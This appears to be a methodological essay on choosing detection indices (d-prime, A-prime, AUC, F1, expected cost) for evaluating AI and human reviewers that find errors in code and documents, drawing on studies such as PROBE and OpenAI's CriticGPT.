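Suppose one referee reads a whole paper and recognises 60% of the errors, while another reads 60% of it and recognises every error there. If both report everything they recognise and have the same false-alarm rate, they get the same d-prime, though more time would help the second referee and might not help the first. The second referee has no evidence about the unread pages, so can only flag errors there by guessing, even with a lower criterion. The ROC curve therefore runs in a straight line from the referee's current hit and false-alarm rates to the top right corner. D-prime and A-prime assume a different curve, and will change if the referee starts guessing.

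There is good evidence that the way AI reviewers search affects how many bugs they find. Paina, Müller and colleagues (*PROBE*, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that programmers fixed in 20 software projects over 18 months, then asked AI agents to find them in the earlier code. Agents that audited a whole project found under 1% of the bugs. Splitting each project into small sets of files, with a separate session for each set, raised that share roughly tenfold.

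Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its findings from 2,027 to 6,636 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%. Precision barely changed, from 6.5% to 7.1%. This suggests that the model examined more of the code or examined it more thoroughly, since a greater willingness to report weak suspicions should have lowered precision. None of the four indices can distinguish a more thorough search from better recognition of errors.

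Some reviewers hardly seem to search. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) attributes the last place of one product, Codex, to low effort, because 141 of its 446 reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. But low effort can't fully explain the low scores, since two products that wrote substantial reviews caught only 3.9% and 3.2% of the flaws.

A reviewer can also recognise a problem and decide that it doesn't matter. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) distinguishes AI reviewers that never noticed a defect in a software patch from those that described it and approved the patch anyway. Scoring the verdict counts both as misses, but scoring the written critique counts the second kind as a hit.

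The choice between those scores can reverse a ranking. In another of Dong's experiments, two AI auditors read short programs eight times each and graded every finding as blocking or advisory. Dong scored them once by their blocking findings and once by any finding at all. The d-primes below follow from the published rates:

| Auditor | Finding that counts | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blocking | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
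| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.47 |
| Second model | Blocking | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.04 |
| Second model | Any | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the two rules behave like two criteria on one ROC curve. For the second model they don't appear to, and changing the rule moves that model from worse than Terra to better. The 0.04 is very imprecise because it is based on flags for only four defective programs and five correct ones. Even so, being willing to mention a problem is clearly different from being willing to call it serious, and signal detection theory has one criterion for both.

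Different errors also give reviewers different kinds of evidence, so a single d-prime or F1 describes a reviewer's performance on one mixture of errors, and a different mixture could put another reviewer first. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the numerical contradictions in text-only manuscripts and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, while neither caught any reversed trends. Paina and colleagues found that faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the bugs that programmers fixed. Missing support for some kinds of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixed bugs.

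### Matching a claim to an error

Using any of the four indices requires first deciding which comments count as catching an error. When reviewers write free critiques, someone has to judge, for example, whether "the statistics in section 4 need more care" counts as catching a wrong p-value in that section.

The rules for crediting a catch vary a great deal. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* credits a catch only if the review identifies both the location and the nature of the error. Song's automatic matcher requires two points for a match and gives three for the right line number, so a claim that names the right line but is wrong about the error can still pass. The matcher also compares keywords in Korean, although 20 of the 30 reviews in one run were in English. Song did not check the matches by hand.

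A lenient scoring rule can nearly double the measured accuracy. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people glimpsed mammograms and then marked where they thought the abnormality was. For dense breast tissue shown for a quarter of a second, they marked the right place on 10.83% of the trials where they had detected something. When the researchers accepted a wider area around the abnormality, the rate for the same marks rose to 20.42%. Some of the increase is luck, because a random mark would fall inside the wider area 9.1% of the time.

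A lenient matcher also inflates hit rates more for longer critiques. Suppose it has a 3% chance of wrongly matching any given claim to a given error, and two reviewers each actually find 40% of the errors. One makes two other claims per document and the other makes ten. If the matcher's mistakes are independent, the first reviewer's measured hit rate is 44% and the second's is 56%. An analyst would probably mistake the gap for a difference in skill or criterion.

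Researchers can check a matcher against human judgments. Xi and colleagues accept a match if the wording is similar enough or an AI judge approves it. In the 253 cases where two human annotators agreed with each other, they counted 63 catches and the matcher counted about 68. Paina and colleagues ask an AI judge whether fixing the reported bug would also fix the known one. The judge's precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6% against 67 matches that experts had confirmed. Simpler methods do worse. Zeng and colleagues found that measures of textual similarity fail to capture the quality of a code review, and that an AI model's overall score for a review agrees poorly with expert preferences.

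### Unplanted flaws and nitpicks

If scorers count a real but unplanted flaw as a false alarm, d-prime and F1 fall. If 15 of the 20 false claims in the first example were real flaws, removing them and their documents would raise d-prime from 1.10 to 1.82 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.73. In *PROBE*, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched known bugs, but a panel of AI judges confirmed that 84% of the unmatched findings it checked were real.

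Signal detection theory also treats an error as either present or absent, but flaws in real work range from trivial to fatal. Pereira and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when it revised its own reviews, caught 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium-severity ones. A benchmark with a larger share of high-severity bugs could therefore give the model a higher hit rate. Two smaller models showed no clear difference by severity, so the gap between them and GPT-5.2 would change too.

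Nitpicks are harder to deal with because they are true. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, invents nothing, and makes one trivial but correct remark about each of 100 clean documents. If the remarks don't count as false alarms, d-prime is 2.83 with the log-linear correction and F1 is 0.75. If they do, F1 falls to 0.46 and d-prime to −2.33, which would ordinarily mean that the reviewer had mixed up flawed and clean work. d-prime is misleading here because a hit requires one particular complaint while any complaint can be a false alarm, so a d-prime of zero no longer means chance performance.

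People don't agree on what a nitpick is. Pereira and colleagues had three AI judges sort the same comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. For single reviews by GPT-5-mini, the judges' estimates of the share of known bugs found ranged from 21.3% to 25.9%, but their estimates of the share of useful comments ranged from 36.6% to 95.5%. Three human experts who classified 60 comments did not do much better, as agreement between pairs ranged from 48% to 75%. The AI judges may have been generous because their instructions reserved "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. Any index that penalises nitpicks will therefore depend on who classifies the comments and what instructions they follow.

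### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure free critiques on realistic work. OpenAI trains its models partly on human ratings, and raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. The team therefore trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to critique code and so help raters find bugs.

The contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this procedure. For evaluation, the team used a separate set of inserted bugs and a set of natural bugs that earlier raters had caught.

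Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered separate questions about the known bug, other severe problems, nitpicks and fake problems, each on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 meant "unsure".

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But the models also produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft produced fewer of these than the models, but more than contractors working alone.

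The contractors' lower catch rate doesn't show that they were worse at recognising bugs, because they also made fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues list shorter reviews first among the reasons for the gap, ahead of missing knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that reported more nonexistent bugs tended to catch more real ones.

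To control this trade-off, the team used a search procedure. It forced the model to begin a comment by quoting a passage of the code, generated four possible continuations, and kept the two that a scoring model liked best. After four rounds it had 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Raising λ favours longer critiques. Four values of λ produced critiques that averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages. For natural bugs, more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff between the two than models alone.

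The curve resembles an ROC curve, but the area under it would not be an AUC. Both evaluation sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the horizontal axis shows spurious claims about flawed code. Changing λ also changes which critique the search selects, so it may do more than shift a criterion. Still, if the curve shows that one critic is more comprehensive than another at the same rate of spurious claims, that critic has the better trade-off, however the evidence is distributed.

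Ratings of whether a critique caught the known bug can be used to calculate a catch rate, and raters agreed on this question more than on the others. These ratings can't be used to calculate d-prime or A-prime, which also need a false-alarm rate, because the evaluation included no clean code. F1 can't be calculated either, because raters recorded whether a critique contained any nitpick or fake problem but not how many, so a critique with one false claim got the same rating as a critique with five.

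Code that a rater had approved would have been a poor substitute for code known to be error-free. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", and people rechecked those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

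The study also had other models judge, yes or no, whether someone had tampered with code. Their scores predicted little about how well critics did. Among the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A d-prime or AUC from a yes/no task may therefore poorly predict how well a model performs when it writes freely.

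### What critique studies have changed since

The largest improvement is that some studies now measure false alarms as well as catches. Dong reports every main catch rate together with the share of correct code that was flagged. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs flawed answers with matched correct ones and subtracts the false-alarm rate (F) from the catch rate (H). This is much better than a catch rate alone, but H − F stays constant across criteria only if the ROC curve is a straight line. The comparison also uses only 14 contract clauses.

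*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes a test of how well people check AI-assisted work, in which true but surprising statements appear alongside the errors. Changing a true statement counts as a false alarm. The test designer knows how many true statements there are, so the false-alarm rate has a natural denominator and d-prime becomes usable. However, the test measures how well people correct a prepared list of statements, which is quite different from writing a critique.

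Researchers have also become more careful about claims that match nothing in the answer key. Paina and colleagues told their AI judges to demonstrate each reported bug by running the code. A person graded 180 findings without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 93% of the 131 that neither had marked inconclusive. In two of the three scientific studies, Dong read every flag on a supposedly clean item and found that some pointed to real defects introduced when the material was prepared.

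Not all studies follow these practices yet. Song still counts a correctly identified defect as a false positive if nobody planted it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested models on both clean and flawed manuscripts, but used the verification prompt that nearly doubled their catch rate only on the flawed ones. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate for that prompt, where one is most needed.

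## Matching the index to the study design

The task reviewers perform largely determines which indices experimenters can calculate. Six designs cover most error-detection studies. In the table, "equal widths" means that the evidence for flawed and clean items follows normal curves of the same width.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it assumes | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on flawed and clean documents | d′, c, A_z; F1 at a stated prevalence | Equal widths (F1 does not need this) | H, F and their counts; d_a for several slopes |
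| Verdict with confidence on every document | AUC, partial area, d_a | Each reviewer uses the scale consistently; normal curves for d_a | All the ROC points, with one curve per reviewer |
| Judgement on each marked statement | d′ and c | Equal widths; separate judgements | H and F per statement, uncertainty by document |
| Choice between an original and its altered twin | Share correct; d′ | No side preference; equal widths for d′ | Share correct for each side |
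| Free critiques of flawed and clean documents | Recall, precision, F1; d′ or AUC only with a document-level verdict or rating | Reliable matching of claims to errors | Recall, false claims per document, share of clean documents flagged |
| Free critiques of flawed documents only | Recall; precision and F1 if someone judges every claim | Reliable matching of claims to errors | Recall beside false claims per document; no sensitivity index |

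### Verdicts on whole documents

For a study with one verdict per document, Brady and colleagues recommend d-prime as the default because most measured ROC curves are bowed. They also ask researchers to report H and F and to check that the conclusion holds under other indices. Agreement between d-prime and A-prime is only weak support for a conclusion, though, because both assume a symmetrical curve. Recalculating d_a for several slopes is a stricter check. If more than about 15% of cases need a correction for perfect scores, Brady and colleagues take this as a sign that the test had too few trials.

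The choice of clean items matters as much as the choice of index. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests whether AI judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard that a later one has replaced. Each of 48 flawed answers comes with three correct ones. The first cites the newer standard, the second cites the old standard as of a date when it was still in force, and the third cites an old standard that a newer document updated without replacing. A judge that flags every old citation will catch the flawed answer but raise a false alarm on the second correct one. In a pilot, one open-weight model behaved almost exactly this way.

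The scoring in that test also keeps hits and false alarms comparable. A judge scores a hit only if it flags the cited standard as replaced, and the same flag on a correct answer counts as a false alarm.

Comparing types of error is harder when they share one set of clean items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge failed 84.0% of clinical notes with a planted error of commission, 9.6% of notes with a planted omission and 8.9% of clean notes, so it hardly detected omissions. These rates give a d-prime of 2.3 for commissions and 0.04 for omissions. But both values use the same false-alarm rate, so the gap between them is just the gap in hit rates on another scale. Brady and colleagues advise against using any sensitivity index in this situation. The gap might arise, for example, because the judge requires stronger evidence before alleging an omission. Researchers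 could test this by counting how often it alleges each kind of error in clean notes.

When every document also gets a confidence rating, researchers can report an AUC. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) reports one for software that scores every translated segment, whether or not the segment contains errors.

Anyone who also reports a hit rate should choose the cut-off before seeing the results. In the clinical study, a second judge scored notes out of 10 for completeness, and flagging every note below 10 caught 44.9% of omissions with a 9.6% false-alarm rate. The researchers chose that cut-off from the same data, and it worked only because this judge gave most clean notes exactly 10.

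### Judgements on marked statements

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes a work-sample test in which candidates check a draft written by an AI. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. Because one draft contains few errors, the paper recommends applying the log-linear correction and estimating sensitivity across several drafts.

The paper also gives the criterion that a candidate should adopt, expressed as the likelihood ratio β:

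$$\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose one statement in ten is wrong, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and correct responses have a value of zero. Then β* is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The candidate should change a statement if the evidence is at least 0.45 times as likely when the statement is wrong as when it is true.

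Under the equal-variance model, dividing the natural logarithm of β* by d-prime gives the best value of c. For a d-prime of 1.48, that is −0.54. If Strict and Lenient from the running example faced these stakes, Lenient's criterion of −0.49 would be nearly ideal, while Strict's, at +0.49, would be much too high. (The paper calls over-reliance on an AI a criterion that is "too lenient". When "yes" means that something is wrong, over-reliance is a criterion that is too strict.)

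The best criterion also depends on the prevalence of errors in the test. If half the statements were wrong, the same costs would give a β* of 0.05 and a best c of −2.02. Candidates can't be expected to find the best criterion without knowing the prevalence and the costs, so test designers who judge them on it should provide both.

The scoring scheme has separate objectives for catching errors and leaving true statements alone. A candidate must meet both to pass, so no one can pass by changing everything. But a candidate could have an AI model do the checking. When the designers gave the test's AI model the source material and drafts with errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. The paper comes from the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test commercially and has so far tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates.

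*Is this Citation on Point?* uses the same design for legal citations. Prompts that directed models more firmly to the cited page raised both recall and the false-alarm rate, so recall alone would exaggerate any gain in sensitivity.

### A choice between two versions

In paired choice, the reviewer has to pick the flawed document from a pair. For a reviewer with no preference for either side, the share correct equals the area under the ROC curve, so under the equal-variance model the formula for A_z can be turned round:

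$$d' = \sqrt{2} \times z(\text{proportion correct})$$

Brady and colleagues prefer paired choices to yes/no questions because reviewers don't have to decide how much evidence justifies a complaint. Each trial draws one item at random from each distribution, so performance depends on the whole of both distributions. In their example, paired choices give Tim a d-prime of 1.65 and John 1.14. Other standard indices calculated from the same choices would also rank Tim first, whereas with yes/no data the ranking can depend on the index.

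A preference for one side can still distort the result. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment in which people favoured the word on the left, and another in which they sometimes answered without looking at every option. Experimenters should put the flawed document on each side equally often and check the two halves separately. Suppose a reviewer picks the left-hand document 97% of the time when it is the flawed one and 42% of the time when it isn't. Only 77.5% of the choices are correct, which gives a d-prime of 1.07. The formula that allows for side preference is

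$$d' = \frac{z(0.97) - z(0.42)}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.47$$

A more serious objection for error detection is that pairing an original with its altered twin changes the task, because the referee can compare the two line by line. A referee who normally reads only 60% of a paper, but recognises every error in that part, could score 100%. The score would measure how well the referee recognises errors, but not how well they search for them. Using two different papers avoids this, but the differences between the papers add noise.

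Researchers can also use twins without showing them side by side. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The researchers planted errors in answers labelled correct and scored the original and altered versions separately. When an AI judge had to catch the error, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the originals, so the planted errors explain only part of that rate. The system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI model had produced naturally, not much more than its rate for the originals.

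### Free critiques with and without clean documents

When reviewers write freely about both flawed and clean documents, researchers can calculate d-prime and an AUC if reviewers also give a final verdict and confidence rating for every document. The critique shows whether the reviewer found the planted error or objected to something else.

Without such a verdict, the hit rate and false-alarm rate can easily end up in different units. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted four defects in each flawed document, then calculated d-prime from the share of defects caught and the share of clean documents flagged. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of catching each defect and flags 20% of clean documents. If the catches are independent, it will find at least one defect in 34% of the flawed documents. Using the 34% gives a d-prime of 0.44, but using the 10% gives −0.44. The paper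 treats a d-prime of zero or below as a failure to separate defective documents from clean ones, but that doesn't follow when one rate is per defect and the other is per document.

If nobody collected verdicts, researchers can still report the catch rate beside the number of false claims per document. *To Err Is Human* (2025) provides most of the data for this. Its AI checker found 60.0% of 90 mistakes inserted into papers. On a separate set of 60 published papers, the checker made 316 claims. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, leaving 53 unconfirmed, or about 0.9 per paper. Combining the precision of 83.2% with the recall of 60.0% would give an F1 of 0.70, but this number would describe neither set of papers, because the precision comes from natural mistakes and the recall from inserted ones.

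If each claim comes with a confidence rating, lowering the confidence required to count a claim traces a free-response ROC curve, which radiologists use to plot hits against false marks per case. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* summarises its data with a variant that counts only the highest-rated false mark on each case, so the horizontal axis cannot exceed 1.

When reviewers write free critiques of only flawed documents, no sensitivity index can be calculated, and false claims about those documents are not a substitute for false alarms on clean ones. If one reviewer catches more errors than another but also makes more false claims, the data can't be used to determine which of them is more sensitive. Adding clean documents is often easy because experimenters who plant errors already have the originals, but no reviewer should see both versions of the same document.

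### One set of results, four rankings

The next table shows the three reviewers' scores from the running example and their ranking under each index. The last column is for the new prevalence, assuming that the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Reviewer | H | d′ | A′ | A_z | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 1.48 | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
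| Lenient | 0.89 | 1.48 | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Careful | 0.84 | 1.99 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| **First** | Lenient | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| **Second** | Careful | Strict and Lenient tie | Strict and Lenient tie | Strict and Lenient tie | Lenient | Strict |
| **Third** | Strict | – | – | – | Strict | Lenient |

Careful ranks first on every measure except the hit rate. The order of Strict and Lenient depends on the index. They tie on d-prime, A-prime and A_z, but all three indices assume a symmetrical ROC curve, so the ties are not independent evidence that Strict and Lenient are equally sensitive.

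### Combining reviewers

Researchers usually want a result for a group of reviewers. If they add up the counts for Strict and Lenient before calculating the rates, H is 0.745, F is 0.255 and d-prime is 1.32, even though each reviewer's d-prime is 1.48. Two reviewers with identical criteria, each with a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, would have a pooled d-prime of 1.48. Comparing the pooled values for these two pairs would suggest a difference in sensitivity where none exists. Brady and colleagues show that averaging the ROC points of two people with different criteria likewise gives a curve below both of their own.

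Calculating d-prime for each reviewer and then averaging avoids this problem, but the average is still biased when each reviewer sees few documents. With ten flawed and ten clean documents, and the log-linear correction, the expected d-prime for Strict or Lenient is about 1.40. Hautus (1997) compared the two methods in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* to find out when each is less biased.

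A hierarchical model avoids having to choose between them. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend one for experiments in which people judge whether speakers are lying. In error detection, the basic equation would be

$$P(\text{flag}) = \Phi(d'x - c)$$

where x is +½ for a flawed document and −½ for a clean one. Substituting these values gives back the usual formulas for H and F. The model estimates d′ and c together, and lets both vary from reviewer to reviewer. Reviewers with few documents borrow information from the rest of the group, so perfect scores no longer need a correction.

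The model can also account for differences between documents. Zloteanu and Vuorre note that some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, and some sound papers probably look suspicious to most reviewers. Analyses that average over such differences tend to underestimate both the effect and its uncertainty. The basic model assumes that the signal and noise distributions have equal widths, and relaxing that assumption requires confidence ratings.

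Whichever index is used, the number of claims is not the sample size. The 704 comments that the AI reviewer made on Litvak's ten psychology papers are evidence about ten papers and the 100 errors in them. If each document contains one planted error, the error and the document are the same unit. If documents contain several, a simple way to estimate uncertainty is to repeatedly draw samples of whole documents at random with replacement, recalculate the index for each sample and see how much it varies. Generalising to other reviewers requires resampling the reviewers as well.

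### Criteria from different benchmarks

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that comparing values of c across studies doesn't show whether one AI model is stricter than another. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two evidence distributions, and that midpoint depends on the examples in the benchmark.

Suppose a reviewer always flags documents whose evidence is at least one standard deviation above the clean average. On a benchmark of subtle errors, where the flawed average is 1, the midpoint is 0.5 and c is +0.5. On a benchmark of blatant errors, where the flawed average is 3, the midpoint is 1.5 and c is −0.5. The reviewer looks strict on the first benchmark and lenient on the second, despite applying the same standard and flagging 16% of clean documents on both. Likewise, the c of −0.94 for the AI overseers in the restaurant experiment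 doesn't show that they would be lenient about errors that are harder to find.

Dong and colleagues studied when AI models choose to act, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They built a test in which a rule calculates how much an action would help, with zero as the boundary for every model. They compared 18 models on this test and on four existing benchmarks. Sensitivity on the new test predicted d-prime on three of the four benchmarks. The criterion on the new test had almost no correlation with c on three of them (−0.01 on When2Call), and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models.

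The new scale has two limitations. Models responded to whether an action would help but not to how much it would help. Also, for 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so the estimated criterion for those 9 is an extrapolation.

Some apparent strictness also came from the wording of the question. Dong and colleagues reversed it so that "no" meant acting, and found that 4 of 16 models mainly preferred the word "no". An error-detection study can check for this by asking some reviewers whether a document contains an error and others whether it is sound.

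### Choosing a reviewer to deploy

A sensitivity index describes what a reviewer could achieve at various criteria, but an editor who hires a reviewer gets one particular criterion. If that criterion can't be changed, the expected cost per document is more useful. With π for the prevalence,

$$\text{cost} = \pi(1-H)\,C_M + (1-\pi)F\,C_{FA}$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 documents, of which 100 are flawed, and counts a false alarm as one unit of cost.

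| Cost of a miss | Strict | Lenient | Careful | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 371 | 160 | 100 | 900 |
| 20 | 899 | 580 | 464 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 45 | 1,899 | 855 | 864 | 4,500 | 900 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the editor is better off without a reviewer. If a miss is 20 times as bad, Careful is the best reviewer and Lenient is well ahead of Strict, although F1 at this prevalence ranks Strict above Lenient. At 45 times, Lenient is slightly better than Careful despite its lower d-prime.

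That last result changes if the editor can persuade Careful to flag more readily. Under the equal-variance model, Careful's best criterion at those costs would give a 96% hit rate and a 43% false-alarm rate, for a total cost of 544. So d-prime was a good guide to which reviewer to instruct, but not to which one to use without instruction.

Relying on a high F1 or AUC can also lead to the wrong choice. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of five thresholds for the same model, the one with the highest F1 (0.738) also had the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. The threshold chosen to minimise cost had an F1 of 0.591 and a cost of 279.5 units.

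*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) describes a lender comparing two models. The worse model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants well near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no decisions. The number of cases a team can check matters for the same reason. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models for a team that cannot check every case, and the one with the higher AUC (0.770 against 0.747) does worse when the team can check the fewest.

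Editors often know the costs of misses and false alarms only roughly. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend averaging the expected cost over the range of plausible cost ratios rather than over every possible ratio. They used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy ranks reviewers by expected cost only if misses and false alarms are equally harmful.

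*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends that any report meant to guide deployment include the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at the criterion that will be used in practice. Those counts should come from natural errors where possible. The database system that withheld at least 70% of each kind of planted error withheld fewer than half of the natural ones, so a cost estimate based on planted errors would have been far too optimistic.
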